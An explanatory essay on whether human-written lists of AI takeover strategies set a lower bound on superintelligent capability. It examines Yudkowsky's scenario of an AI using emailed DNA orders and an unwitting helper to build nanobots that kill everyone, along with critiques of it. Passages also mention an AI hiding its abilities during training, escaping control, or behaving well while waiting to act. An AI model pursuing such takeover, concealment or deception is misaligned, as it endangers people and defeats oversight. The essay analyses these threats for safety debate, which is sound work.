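# Do human-written lists of AI strategies give a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do?

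## The lower-bound argument and the conditions it needs

A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds the best human performance in almost every field of thought. Nobody has yet observed one, so people often argue about what one could do by describing particular ways it might gain power or cause harm, such as breaking into computer networks or persuading people to act for it. Many then add that a far more capable system would find better ways than any human author, so the description is a lower bound on what it could do.

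In mathematics, a lower bound is a level that the true value is certain to reach or exceed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, applies the term to his best-known scenario, in which an AI emails DNA sequences to a firm that ships back proteins, then has a human helper mix the proteins into the beginnings of a nanotechnology factory. Calling the scenario a lower bound is attractive in a debate because it seems to answer any critic who finds a flaw in the plan, since a cleverer agent would have found a way around it.

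### The argument in words and in symbols

Here, a strategy list is a set of ways to reach a goal that people wrote down before the event, and its unlisted remainder is everything the list omits. If a superintelligence can use every strategy on the list and others too, its best strategy is at least as good as the best listed one.

In symbols, let L be the list, S the set of all strategies open to the agent, and v(s) the degree to which a strategy s achieves the goal. If L is part of S, then

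max of v(s) over S ≥ max of v(s) over L.

This is true whenever one set contains another. For example, a burglar with ten keys can open every door that he could open with three of them. The proof doesn't depend on intelligence, and it doesn't show how high the right-hand side is. If none of the three keys fits any lock, the inequality still holds, but it guarantees only that the burglar can open at least zero doors. The argument therefore depends mainly on a further premise, that at least one strategy on the list would work.

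Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* comes closest to a published version of the inequality. Arbital was a website of explanatory articles, and Yudkowsky wrote this one as part of a series on advanced AI. He calls an agent instrumentally efficient, relative to humans in some domain, if its strategy always achieves at least as much, by the agent's own preferences, as the best strategy humans can think of in that domain. His example is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. If someone predicts that it will follow plan X, and a human can see that plan Y would yield more paperclips, Yudkowsky infers that the AI will not follow X. If it does follow X, then either X was better than it looked or Y had a flaw the human missed.

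A list may give a weaker lower bound than it appears to, because its plans may have flaws that the people who wrote them missed. An efficient agent does at least as well as plan Y would actually do, but plan Y may do much worse than its author believed.

Yudkowsky also requires that the agent be able to conceive of any useful strategy that humans can conceive of. Around 2015, he knew of no agent that met the definition outside very limited domains such as tic-tac-toe. A commenter on the page objected that people usually have in mind systems that are smarter than humans in some ways, and that being smarter in every way is sufficient for many interesting results but necessary for almost none of them. Another contributor agreed that the assumption is often stronger than the conclusion requires. It is still useful here, because a system that was brilliant at most things but had a blind spot could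 miss an item on a human list. Publishing the list makes this less likely, since the system can read it.

### Four conditions on a listed strategy

A listed strategy must meet four conditions to work, which can be illustrated by a prisoner's plan to tunnel out of his cell. First, the plan must be physically possible, so the ground must be of a kind that a tunnel can pass through. Second, the prisoner must be able to finish with the resources and time he has, and he may not be able to dig through forty metres of clay with a teaspoon in a two-year sentence. Third, the plan must survive his opponents' response, because guards who notice fresh soil in the yard will search the cells. Fourth, he must be able to carry out every step, including the dull ones the plan leaves out, because a tunnel that stops a metre short of the wall does not free him.

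Extra intelligence cannot make a plan work if physics forbids it. It may help a superintelligence save time, stretch resources and anticipate what guards will do, but nobody can say in advance by how much. The lower-bound argument tends to become circular at this point. A critic objects that a listed strategy fails at a certain step, and the defender answers that a superintelligence would find a way past it. Perhaps it would, but that way is not on the list, so the defender is no longer using the list as evidence and is instead assuming that unlisted strategies include whatever the argument needs.

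The post *one does not simply replace the humans* discusses Yudkowsky's general claim and the nanotechnology scenario heKi uses as an example to support it. The general claim is that a sufficiently capable system with even a modest channel of influence on the world would have little difficulty becoming overpowering without human infrastructure. If the example fails, the general claim may still be true, but it needs other support.

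### How much a list of doubtful entries guarantees

Few authors would claim that any single strategy on their list is certain to work. They are more likely to think that at least one must work. How far that is justified depends on how the strategies are related, as the invented figures below illustrate.

Suppose, for illustration, that a list has five strategies, each with a 20% chance of being workable. (A strategy with a 67% chance of meeting each of the four conditions, independently of the other conditions, would have about a 20% chance of meeting all four.) If the strategies are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.8^5, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one works is about 67%.

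Suppose instead that all five entries depend on one shared assumption, such as that the AI can operate for months without anyone noticing, and that this assumption is 30% likely to be true. Each entry still has a 20% chance of working if it works two times in three when the assumption holds and never when it does not. If the assumption holds, the chance that at least one of the five works is 99.6%. But the assumption is only 30% likely to hold, so the overall chance is about 30%. Adding more entries that rest on the same assumption would add almost nothing, because the overall chance cannot exceed 30%.

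If the five entries are versions of one idea and succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one works falls to 20%. If no two of them could both work, the chance would be 100%, because exactly one would always work. In general, the chance lies between that of the best single entry and the sum of all the chances. If we don't know how the entries depend on one another, we can rely only on the bottom of that range. For this list the bottom is 20%, the same as for its best entry alone, and even that holds only if the 20% estimate was sound.

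An author who offers a long list as a lower bound therefore needs to include an entry that is strong by itself or give grounds for thinking that the entries would fail for different reasons, because length alone is not enough.

### Existing, finding and choosing

Arguments about superintelligence often treat three separate claims as one: that a workable strategy exists, that the agent would find it, and that the agent would choose it.

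Buying the ticket with the right number wins a lottery jackpot, but no amount of thought will identify that number beforehand. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* contains a similar objection. Exact simulation of the world grows exponentially more complex the further ahead one looks, and errors in simplified models accumulate, so past a certain point more intelligence brings only limited benefit. The objection is strongest against strategies that depend on a long chain of foreseen events and much weaker against those that an agent can correct as it goes along.

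The five-strategy example has the same kind of gap. If the entries are independent, there is a 67% chance that at least one of them works, but an agent with this list does not necessarily have a 67% chance of success. Suppose that a failed attempt would alert its opponents, and that the agent is no better than the people who wrote the list at telling a good entry from a bad one. It picks one entry and succeeds 20% of the time. To reach 67%, it must know which entry works before it acts, or be free to try one after another.

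Which strategy an agent chooses depends on its goals and its other options. An agent with no use for power still has a best strategy for gaining it but never uses that strategy. An agent that does want power will skip a listed strategy if it has a better one, so anyone who believes that a superintelligence has better options than those on the list should not expect the listed scenario to happen. Accordingly, Yudkowsky declines to predict that the AI in the paperclip example will use plan Y. In Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents*, he compares an efficient agent to a machine that always outputs whatever leads to the most paperclips. He recommends this comparison for thinking about which policies the agent would choose, but warns against using it to judge how capable the agent is.

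### Why smarter agents are hard to predict

The belief that a superintelligence could do more than a list contains needs its own arguments, separate from those about the value of the list's entries. Yudkowsky set out several on Arbital.

Vingean unpredictability is our inability to predict the exact moves of an agent that plans better than we do, even when we can predict that it will succeed. It is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who wanted to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell told him that neither he nor anyone else could write it. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* explains why using the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves.

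*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) turns this into a short proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the superintelligence, which by definition no person is. A reader commenting on Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* points out that somebody with enough paper could run Deep Blue's calculations by hand and so predict every move. The proof therefore needs a predictor who works unaided and in reasonable time. It also rules out only precise and consistent prediction. A beginner can foresee many of a master's moves, such as the recapture of a piece, without being able to play like one, and Yampolskiy allows that people can predict better than chance. An item on a human list could therefore still be what a superintelligence would do.

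An observer can sometimes predict the outcome of a game without being able to predict the moves. Yudkowsky illustrates this with an imaginary chess player called RandomBlue, which picks each move at random according to the probabilities that a human opponent assigns to Deep Blue's next move. The opponent's forecast for any single move is the same for both players, yet he expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a surprising move, he fears that he has missed something, whereas the same move from RandomBlue encourages him. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page in the online supplement to the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same point with the chess program Stockfish 17 and extends it beyond chess, arguing that the smarter an AI is, the easier it is to predict that it will reach its goal.

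That extension assumes that the goal is achievable. The rules of chess give each player pieces and a legal way to reach checkmate, so much of what the four conditions require is in place before the game begins. Outside games, no rules provide the means to reach a goal or ensure that a way to reach it exists.

### Rich domains and strong uncontainability

A perfect tic-tac-toe player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy, because people can play the game perfectly too. Yudkowsky (2015) uses this example in *Cognitive uncontainability* to counter the idea that a more intelligent agent can always surprise a less intelligent one. Such surprises require a rich domain, meaning one too large and too poorly understood for people to search all the good strategies or rule out the rest.

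Yudkowsky adds that the perfect tic-tac-toe player is unsurprising only while it is confined to the board. If it could make its transistors act as a radio, get onto the internet and pay a bystander to punch the opponent, it would be acting in the real world, where far more is possible than in tic-tac-toe. A chess novice cannot imagine everything that a strong program might do on the board, but he can be sure that it will not reach out and knock the board over. Yudkowsky also notes that unpredictability does not always come from superior ability, since a duller system can surprise humans by searching where they have difficulty looking.

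The most extreme case is strong uncontainability, in which an agent has strategies that we would not recognise as workable even if we saw them, because they use facts we lack. Yudkowsky's example is a person in the 11th century who wants to cool a house. This person could understand how running cold river water over nearby surfaces would help, but would not recognise a drawing of an air conditioner as a solution, because nothing known at the time explains why the device would make anything colder.

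A list can fail by omitting the best methods or by including methods that don't work, and the medieval householder's situation separates the two. His list of cooling methods would have omitted air conditioning, but it would still have given a true lower bound because river water works. If he had listed only charms against the heat, the later invention of air conditioning would have proved him right that houses can be cooled, but it would not have shown that the charms worked.

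Yampolskiy quotes the main arguments for and against strong uncontainability from the Arbital pages. One argument for it is that some domains are very rich, especially human psychology, where discoveries of ways to exploit people have often been surprising. Another is an induction from history: the 10th century could not have contained the 20th, although the people of both were biologically the same, and it would be odd if ours were the first generation to know the true laws of the universe.

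One objection to this is that people know some domains very well. Chemists have measured the rules of chemical reactions precisely and understand where those rules come from, so it is reasonable to believe that no agent, however smart, could turn lead into gold with non-radioactive chemical reagents. Chemistry rules out only that class of methods, not the result, because nuclear reactions can make gold, by a route that no alchemist could have listed. A weaker argument for limits starts from the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why such a large universe shows no sign of other civilisations. If undiscovered physics allowed faster-than-light travel, the absence of signs would be harder to explain, which is slight evidence that even the most powerful agents cannot travel that fast.

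Yampolskiy also quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen, who thinks that people can usefully work on excluding possibilities for a world with dominant AI, starting from the laws of physics. Such exclusions are useful but few. They rule out perpetual motion and making gold in a test tube. We can't use them to determine whether an AI could persuade a particular official or take over a particular company, and strategies for gaining power depend mostly on actions of that kind.

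### Unconceived alternatives

The induction from the 10th century to the 20th has a more careful counterpart in the philosophy of science. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), Kyle Stanford raised what he calls the problem of unconceived alternatives as an objection to scientific realism, roughly the view that our best theories are approximately true even where they describe things nobody can observe. Scientists accept a theory when it fits the evidence better than its rivals, but they can compare it only with rivals somebody has thought of.

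Kyle Stanford's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, sets out the argument. Scientists accept the theory that the evidence supports better than any known competitor, and later inquiry turns up a radically different theory that the old evidence would have supported just as well. Mechanics moved from Aristotle to Descartes to Newton to the present theories, and at each stage the existing evidence also strongly supported a successor that nobody had yet conceived. Stanford considers this pattern typical and infers that today's theories probably also have well-supported alternatives that we haven't conceived. Much of his case consists of historical examples meant to show that earlier scientists never thought of the later theories, rather than considering and rejecting them. He concedes that the historical record is fallible evidence, not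 proof.

If scientists with every incentive to think of rival theories have regularly missed them, it would be surprising if the people who write strategy lists had thought of every strategy. This is good support for the view that many strategies are unlisted. But the possibility of missed theories also weakens some of the listed strategies that were supposed to make up the minimum, because any doubt about a current theory of biology or materials applies to the strategies that rely on it.

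How far it weakens them depends on how well Stanford's argument withstands criticism. Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don’t know can’t hurt you*, grants that scientists fail to conceive of promising alternatives, which he considers well known, but he disputes that everything in a theory is equally at risk. Physicists from Thomson to Bohr and beyond held very different theories of the electron, but they all believed that it has negative charge, and their ability to manipulate charged things in highly systematic ways gave them good reason to. He argues that detailed causal knowledge of this sort tends to survive when the theory around it changes. Applied to strategy lists, his reply gives some protection to entries that use only effects people already produce on demand, but none to entries that need a technique nobody has yet made work.

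### Reading a list as an upper bound

An upper bound is a level that the true value cannot exceed. People treat a strategy list as an upper bound, without meaning to, whenever they go from "we can think of no way" to "there is no way". The inequality at the start of the argument does not support this inference. If every strategy on a list fails, the lower bound drops to zero, and how much the agent can do remains as uncertain as before.

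A failed search is still some evidence. Dellsén, in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, another reply to Stanford, works out how much. He asks how likely it is that a theory has no equally good rival, given that nobody has found one. Let p be the chance that no rival exists, judged before anyone has looked, and let s be the chance that the search would have found a rival if there were one. He calls s the sensitivity of the search. By Bayes' theorem the chance that no rival exists, after a search that found none, is

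1 / (1 + (1 − s)(1/p − 1)).

With p at 20% and s at 90%, the result is about 71%, so a thorough search that finds nothing can make an unlikely hypothesis probable. With s at 10%, the result is about 22%, barely higher than the original 20%. The formula also works with "workable strategy" in place of "rival". If people look for a way an AI could escape some control and find none, that is strong evidence that none exists if they would probably have found one, and almost no evidence otherwise.

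Dellsén names four things that indicate how sensitive a search has been: how easily people can think about the domain, how willing they are to consider alternatives, how many capable people are searching, and for how long. He therefore thinks many present theories are safer than Stanford's historical examples. Fresnel's theory of light as a wave in an ether was less than four decades old, and the profession was small, when Maxwell offered a rival in 1855. The photon theory has lasted more than a century in a far larger profession. Dellsén admits exceptions, the obvious one being Newtonian mechanics, which many able people studied for a long time before Einstein replaced it.

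The search for ways to make gold by chemistry scores well on these indicators because many people tried for centuries and had strong incentives to succeed. The search for what a superintelligence could do scores badly because it is only a few decades old, the range of possible strategies is extremely wide, and the people searching are by definition less capable than the agent whose options they are trying to list. Their failure to think of a strategy is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

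People make the same error on a larger scale when they treat one kind of scenario as the whole danger. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, observes that many people dismiss existential risk altogether because they find it implausible that a superintelligence would escape human control. He thinks they are mistaken, because the main danger is the raw power such systems would confer and how much easier they would make it to create dangerous technologies. Both dangers remain even if every system does exactly what its owner tells it to.

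## Yudkowsky's nanotechnology scenario

Yudkowsky published the best-known version of his scenario in June 2022, in an online essay called *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that can do most kinds of mental work at least as well as people. The essay makes 43 numbered points about why he expects such a system to kill everyone. Point 2 gives the scenario as an example of how an AI could gain overwhelming power without human infrastructure. Yudkowsky calls the scenario his "lower-bound model" of how a sufficiently powerful intelligence would kill everyone.

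Once the human helper has mixed the proteins made from the emailed DNA order, the proteins form a crude factory. The factory builds more advanced machinery, which makes microscopic robots that copy themselves using sunlight and common elements from the air. The robots spread around the world unnoticed and kill everyone at the same moment. Yudkowsky named them "diamondoid bacteria", where "diamondoid" means made of something as strong and stiff as diamond. He had described the opening stages in much the same way in 2008.

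### What Drexler's analysis supports

Yudkowsky says he uses nanotechnology as his example because people have already analyzed what it could achieve in fair detail. Most of that analysis comes from the American engineer Eric Drexler, who set it out in a 1991 doctoral thesis and in the book *Nanosystems* (1992). Chemists normally make molecules by mixing ingredients in a liquid or gas and letting them collide at random. Drexler proposed mechanosynthesis, in which tiny mechanical arms would push reactive molecules exactly into place. He designed gears, bearings, arms and computers on this scale and calculated how strong, fast and efficient they would be.

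Drexler made cautious assumptions, so his figures are meant as a lower bound on how well the finished machines would perform. The scenario requires a lower bound on what an AI could do before any such machines exist. Similarly, a Victorian engineer who correctly calculated the speed of a jet airliner would not have shown that anyone could build one within months.

Several parts of the scenario therefore have no support in *Nanosystems*. Drexler expected engineered proteins to be a first step towards his factories, but he did not show that a designer could get from one to the other without a long programme of laboratory work. He also did not show that one unwitting helper could do the physical work, or that nobody would notice. His machinery runs mainly in a sealed vacuum, whereas Yudkowsky's robots have to survive in the open air and in human blood.

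### The dispute between Drexler and Smalley

Richard Smalley, an American chemist who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecules called buckyballs, argued in 2001 that Drexler's machines could not work. He made two objections, which became known as "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers". The first was that a chemical reaction involves several neighbouring atoms, so a machine that fully controlled it would need an arm for each of them, and that many arms would not fit because they are made of atoms too. The second was that an atom might stick to the arm carrying it, so the machine could not release it.

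Drexler replied, in open letters and then in a published exchange with Smalley in 2003, that he had never proposed fingers of this kind. His machine would hold one reactive molecule at the end of an arm and press it against its target, and the ordinary forces between atoms would complete the reaction. He also pointed out that living cells contain ribosomes, molecular machines that assemble proteins. Smalley answered that anything able to control a reaction so precisely would have to be much like an enzyme. He argued that enzymes need water, and that a factory that worked in water could not make materials such as steel or crystalline silicon. When Drexler said his factory would use neither enzymes nor water, Smalley complained that Drexler had left out the chemistry.

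Drexler's supporters say that Smalley refuted a design Drexler never proposed. They have a point, because the objection about fat fingers applies only to a design that grips every atom. But Smalley was right to ask which chemical reactions the machine would use. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient this kind of manufacturing would be. So it is still unsettled whether the scenario meets the first of the four conditions for a listed strategy, physical possibility.

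### What laboratories had built by 2023

A small group of scientists called the Nanofactory Collaboration, led by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle from the early 2000s, tried to build what Drexler had described. The computational physicist titotal examined their progress in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023). The group planned to place atoms on a diamond surface, then assemble complex structures, then run many assemblers in parallel, and finally build a factory that could make almost anything, including a copy of itself. They expected to finish the first three stages by 2023 and to have commercial factories by 2030.

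Nearly all their work was theoretical. In a representative paper they simulated a tool meant to carry a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond surface, bond the pair there and pull away. The tool can't grip by friction at this scale, so it has to bond to whatever it carries. titotal compares this to laying bricks by gluing your hand to each brick, gluing the brick to the wall and then ripping your hand away. Pulling the tool off the surface took about 5 electronvolts (a unit of energy used for single atoms), but it took less energy for the carbon pair to come away with the tool. In the simulations, a tool tipped with germanium failed to leave the pair behind four times out of five, and one tipped with silicon failed every time. Two tools that touched could also fuse and ruin each other.

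This is Smalley's "sticky fingers" problem again, in work by people who wanted the machine to succeed. They later published a more advanced simulation in which the germanium tool worked every time. titotal found that result surprising but did not feel able to judge it.

Only one experimental team joined the project, under Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham. Moriarty had begun as a critic. In a 2004 debate with a supporter of Drexler's ideas, he said he had lost count of the experiments ruined because a molecule stuck permanently to the tip of his microscope instead of moving where he pushed it. His team started work in 2008 and spent ten months on diamond, but got only a few images, which would have been too blurred to show whether an atom had landed in the right place. This type of microscope scans the surface with a very fine tip. On silicon, a researcher can repair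 a damaged tip by pressing it gently into the sample. Diamond is too hard for that, so the researcher has to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back.

The team switched to silicon and used the microscope tip to operate a tiny mechanical switch. Nobody in the collaboration ever placed carbon atoms on diamond, and titotal found little published on the subject after 2013, although a reader replied that two or three private companies were still pursuing it. Moriarty told him that researchers had not yet used such microscopes to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure, 33 years after IBM scientists spelled out the company's name in xenon atoms.

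Other kinds of nanotechnology had made more progress. Chemists had made molecular "cars" that roll across a surface and a molecular arm that picks up and moves a cargo molecule, and biologists had folded DNA into boxes and other shapes. titotal concluded that diamond was probably the wrong material, and that Drexler-style factories were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all.

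The review by titotal is good evidence against the particular machines in the scenario and weaker evidence against nanotechnology in general. One experimental team worked on diamond for ten months and could easily have missed a method that exists, so the search had low sensitivity, in the terms Dellsén uses for scientific theories. When titotal considered how AI might speed up the research in the next decade or so, he also assumed that there would be no sudden explosion in machine intelligence. Several readers objected that such an explosion was the case at issue.

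One of these readers asked what a million superintelligences could do in a few years. He thought it about 80% likely that a self-copying factory made of diamond-like material is possible in principle, and guessed that the superintelligences would have about a 50% chance of producing some very powerful kind of nanofactory. He thought there was only about a 5% chance that it would be made of diamond-like material, because a material that was merely good enough would probably take far less work. titotal was much more doubtful that diamond could work, and put the chance between 0 and 10%. He was more than 95% confident that some self-copying machine more impressive than a bacterium is physically possible, but had no idea how much more impressive. Both thought that an AI was unlikely to build the diamond-like machines Yudkowsky described, but that something in the same general family could exist.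 They disagreed about whether diamond could work at all, and about how quickly anyone could build a nanofactory from something else.

### Stronger materials

When Yudkowsky used the word "diamondoid", people kept objecting that nobody knows how to build diamond atom by atom. He began to speak of "covalently bonded" equivalents of biology instead. A covalent bond is a strong link between atoms that share electrons. He argues that flesh is weak because proteins are long chains held in their folded shape by weak forces, which he compares to static cling, and that an engineered machine could have strong bonds throughout, as diamond does.

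In a follow-up post, *Why Yudkowsky is wrong about covalently bonded equivalents*, titotal objected that the new name distinguished nothing, because all living things contain covalent bonds. These bonds form the backbone of every protein, and weaker forces hold its folds in place. He compared a protein to a steel wire whose loops are fastened with welds, glue and string. Calling the wire weak because of the string exaggerates its weakness. For example, when heat undoes a protein's folds, the chain often survives and refolds as it cools. Yudkowsky withdrew his phrase that biology "sticks to ionic bonds and static cling", because lignin, the substance that makes wood strong, is a counterexample.

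Yudkowsky kept his main claim in the same discussion, writing that molecular systems far stronger than living ones are physically possible, and that their existence "sets a lower bound" on the means by which a highly intelligent and indifferent agent could kill people. In his view, evolution never produced such systems because it works through small mutations, which makes designs such as a freely rotating wheel very hard to reach.

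The comparison with diamond also oversimplifies strength. *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials*, another reply, distinguishes resistance to pulling, crushing and sudden impact. A large diamond withstands impact less well than some materials made of protein, and badly joined diamond crystals could crumble like sand. titotal adds that enzymes can drive reactions because they are flexible, so a stiffer machine might be worse at the chemistry it needs to copy itself.

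If Yudkowsky is right on every point about materials, then machines tougher than bacteria are physically possible. But a lower bound on what an agent could do also depends on whether it could make such a machine starting from today's laboratories, which the comment does not address.

### Whether a design could work without experiments

dankrad (2023), in *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligance*, leaves aside whether self-copying robots are possible and asks whether an AI could design them without a long series of laboratory tests. dankrad thinks not. Even an AI that learns from far less data than people do cannot learn from no data, and people have not yet collected data on how the parts of such a machine behave.

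Experienced engineers can sometimes build a complicated device, such as a new circuit board, from a drawing and have it work the first time. dankrad replies that these engineers are using chips whose behaviour other people have already measured thoroughly and made predictable, and that no comparable set of parts exists for nanomachines.

An AI might hope to replace experiments with simulation, since physicists know the laws that govern atoms very well. The difficulty is the amount of calculation. An exact quantum description of N electrons depends on the positions of all of them at once, and each position has three coordinates. If the simulation allows only 10 values for each coordinate, it must store

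10^(3N) numbers.

One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the smallest unit of table salt, have 28 electrons between them. Storing their exact state this way would take 10^84 numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Chemists avoid this by approximating. The most common method, density functional theory, calculates only how densely the electrons fill each point in space, so the same grid needs about 1,000 numbers however many electrons there are. The approximation introduces errors, which can be larger than the small energy differences that decide whether a reaction goes the right way. In the simulated diamond tool, a small difference of this kind decided whether the tool left the carbon pair on the surface or pulled it off again.

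Readers who defended Yudkowsky had good replies to this. An AI could check a fast method against a slow and accurate one, or against the many experimental results already online. It could run computationally demanding simulations only for a few basic parts and then treat those parts as known, as circuit designers do with transistors. It could also choose parts for their predictability. Drexler similarly argues in a later book, *Radical Abundance*, that nobody can predict how water swirls inside a pipe, but a plumber can still rely on the pipe to deliver water.

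How strong these replies are depends on how often the AI makes mistakes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a design has 50 untested steps that must all work. If each has a 95% chance of working, independently of the others, the whole design has a 0.95^50, or about 8%, chance of working. At 99% per step, the chance rises to about 61%. A superintelligence might well reach 99% where people would reach 95%, and it might add back-up systems that tolerate a failed step. But nobody can estimate the chance per step for machines that don't exist, and guaranteeing that the design would work requires that estimate.

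Two further shortcuts seem less promising. An AI could start from living cells, which already copy themselves, but dankrad points out that it would still need a great deal of research to make the cells communicate and run software. It could also disguise its experiments as harmless work, but most of what it needed to learn would be specific to nanomachines, so it could not learn this from unrelated experiments.

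dankrad concludes that for at least several years an AI would need extensive help from first-rate human laboratories, though better robots, automated factories or quantum computers could change this over a few decades. The scenario then has trouble with the second condition, enough time and resources.

### Secrecy and speed

The need for experiments also makes the plan harder to hide. A single helper with a beaker can work unnoticed if the first attempt succeeds, but a programme with hundreds of failed attempts needs suppliers, equipment and skilled staff, and any of the people involved may wonder what they are making. titotal thinks people would have a very good chance of detecting and stopping such a programme if they bothered to look.

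In the discussion under his review, he argued that an AI in this position would have to either rely on human laboratory workers, which would limit its research to a human pace, or wait for people to build it a specialised automated laboratory. The reader who had imagined a million superintelligences replied that they need not work in secret, and that with an obedient nation to serve them, they could build such a laboratory in perhaps a year or two.

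This answer keeps the plan fast but gives up its secrecy. Yudkowsky's version shows how an AI that starts with an internet connection and one gullible assistant could become overwhelmingly powerful. In the revised version, the AI is already overwhelmingly powerful because it starts in command of a nation, and the scenario doesn't explain how it got there.

### Protein folding as a precedent

Yudkowsky's best reply to sceptics is that they have been wrong before. When he first used the scenario, he writes, critics asked how even a superintelligence could solve the protein folding problem without a computer the size of a planet. The problem is to predict a protein's folded shape from the sequence of units in its chain. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, a program nowhere near a superintelligence, predicted the shapes of many proteins with close to the accuracy of laboratory measurements.

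The first reader to respond to dankrad's post says that in 2008, protein folding looked like the hardest step on the way to nanotechnology. At the time, he argued only that a superintelligence could solve it for specially chosen proteins that fold predictably. A far weaker system then solved it much more generally. He thinks anyone who reasoned in dankrad's style would have confidently ruled this out.

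Calculating every force on a folding protein is hopelessly slow, but critics were wrong to assume that every solution required that calculation. AlphaFold 2 predicts protein structures without it. Critics who now object that an AI could never simulate a nanomachine exactly may be making the same mistake if they assume that designing one requires an exact simulation.

But the shortcut depended on experiments. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had spent about half a century measuring. There is no such data for Drexler's type of molecular machines, because nobody has built any. The precedent supports the view that a capable system can get much more out of existing data than people expect, but it doesn't answer dankrad's point about missing data.

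Another reader replied that AlphaFold 2 still made many errors and could not predict how proteins interact. DeepMind has since reduced the second weakness with AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, which predicts how proteins fit together with one another and with other molecules. Half of that year's Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for AlphaFold 2, and the other half went to David Baker for designing new proteins by computer. In the first stage of the scenario, the AI has to invent proteins that assemble themselves into something useful, and progress in protein design makes this more plausible than it was in 2008. That progress matters much less for the later change from proteins to diamond-like materials, where the tools stuck together and Moriarty's images were blurred.

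Optimists about nanotechnology have been wrong too. In 1995 Drexler roughly estimated that it would arrive in 2015, and in 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that it would come no later than 2010. The doubters were too pessimistic about protein folding, so the history gives neither side much reason for confidence about the steps that remain.

### What follows if the example fails

Defenders of Yudkowsky often reply to titotal that the scenario is only an example. One reader compared the debate to an argument about whether a saboteur can sink a ship. Asked how he could do it, someone suggests that he might blow up the boilers. An engineer then shows that the boilers cannot explode, but the saboteur may still have other ways to sink the ship.

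As a matter of logic, this is correct. But another reader pointed out that people who are asked for an example usually give one of their best, so its failure should lower their confidence at least a little. Bayes' theorem shows how much. Let g be the probability that some workable strategy exists, judged before anyone has examined the example, and let e be the probability that the example works if any strategy does. When the example turns out to fail, the probability that some strategy works becomes

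g(1 − e) / (1 − ge).

If g is 80% and the example was a strong one, with e at 50%, its failure lowers the probability of the general claim to about 67%. If the example was only a loose illustration, with e at 5%, the probability falls only to about 79%. The size of the drop depends on how much the example supported the claim, so a defender who says the scenario's failure would hardly matter cannot also use the scenario as strong evidence.

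Once the scenario's defender appeals instead to strategies that nobody has described, the scenario can no longer provide the lower bound. The bound has to come from another entry on the list.

A replacement for the nanotechnology scenario supports Yudkowsky's general claim only if the AI no longer needs people afterwards, because he says that an AI could become independent of human infrastructure without much difficulty. dankrad accepts that an AI might find easier ways to kill most people, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war. But most of these would leave it without anyone to make its chips or run its power stations, so an AI that wanted to survive would have a reason to wait. During that time it might behave well for its own purposes, and people could go on studying and correcting it.

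### Future defenders and earlier systems

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, answered Yudkowsky's essay later in June 2022 with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022). He agrees with much of what Yudkowsky wrote. He thinks powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and permanently taking control from humanity, possibly in an abrupt coup. He also sees very little chance that people would keep meaningful control of their future if somebody were running an extremely powerful AI with the wrong goals on a server farm.

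Christiano objects that Yudkowsky is inconsistent about ideas that nobody has had yet. When Yudkowsky considers AI systems that want to cause trouble, he asks whether any plan would work and lets them fill in the details later. When he considers a safety proposal, such as using tools that reveal a model's internal workings to guide its training, he often finds a flaw in one version and gives up on the whole approach. Christiano says that future researchers will also choose their details, so the right question is whether any version they could devise would work.

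He makes this point about research into AI safety, but it also applies to defence in general, including defence against the nanotechnology scenario. The lower-bound inequality adds strategies for the attacker and leaves the defenders as they were. If defenders can respond, the value of an attack s depends on the defence d that they use against it. Let S be all the attacks open to the agent and D all the defences open to its opponents, and let v(s, d) be how well the attack does against that defence. If the defenders choose the best answer to each attack, the most the agent can achieve is

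max over s in S of [min over d in D of v(s, d)].

Adding attacks to S can never lower this number, and adding defences to D can never raise it. An author who shows that an attack beats every defence known today has left out unknown attacks and unknown defences. His result could be higher or lower than the true value, so it isn't a lower bound.

However, an attacker who acts by surprise needs only one plan that works, while the formula assumes that defenders can find the right answer in time. Yudkowsky's main argument for pessimism is that humanity must succeed on its first try with a dangerously capable system, because a failure would leave nobody to try again. Christiano agrees about the first try but thinks researchers can learn more beforehand than Yudkowsky allows, because they can experiment on weaker systems and study small-scale versions of the same failures. He also notes that people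 will certainly be trying to make AI safe, whereas AI systems will be trying to cause trouble only if those people have already partly failed. He wants Yudkowsky to treat the difference between attackers and defenders as a matter of degree.

Christiano's other main objection concerns timing. Yudkowsky tends to imagine a single extraordinarily capable AI arriving in a world much like today's. Christiano expects abilities to grow more gradually, so that many slightly weaker systems will have done slightly less impressive work before any system can invent nanotechnology. By then, the weaker systems would have greatly advanced human research, including research that helps defenders. He doubts that an AI could conceal its abilities throughout this period, because developers keep training systems to do things that look impressive, and training would select against systems that held back.

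If Christiano is right, a superintelligence would never face the world of 2022, as it does in the scenario. This doesn't guarantee safety, because he thinks the weaker systems that came before it would either have greatly advanced human research or have already killed everyone "in more boring ways".

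## Takeover scenarios that assume little more than human ability

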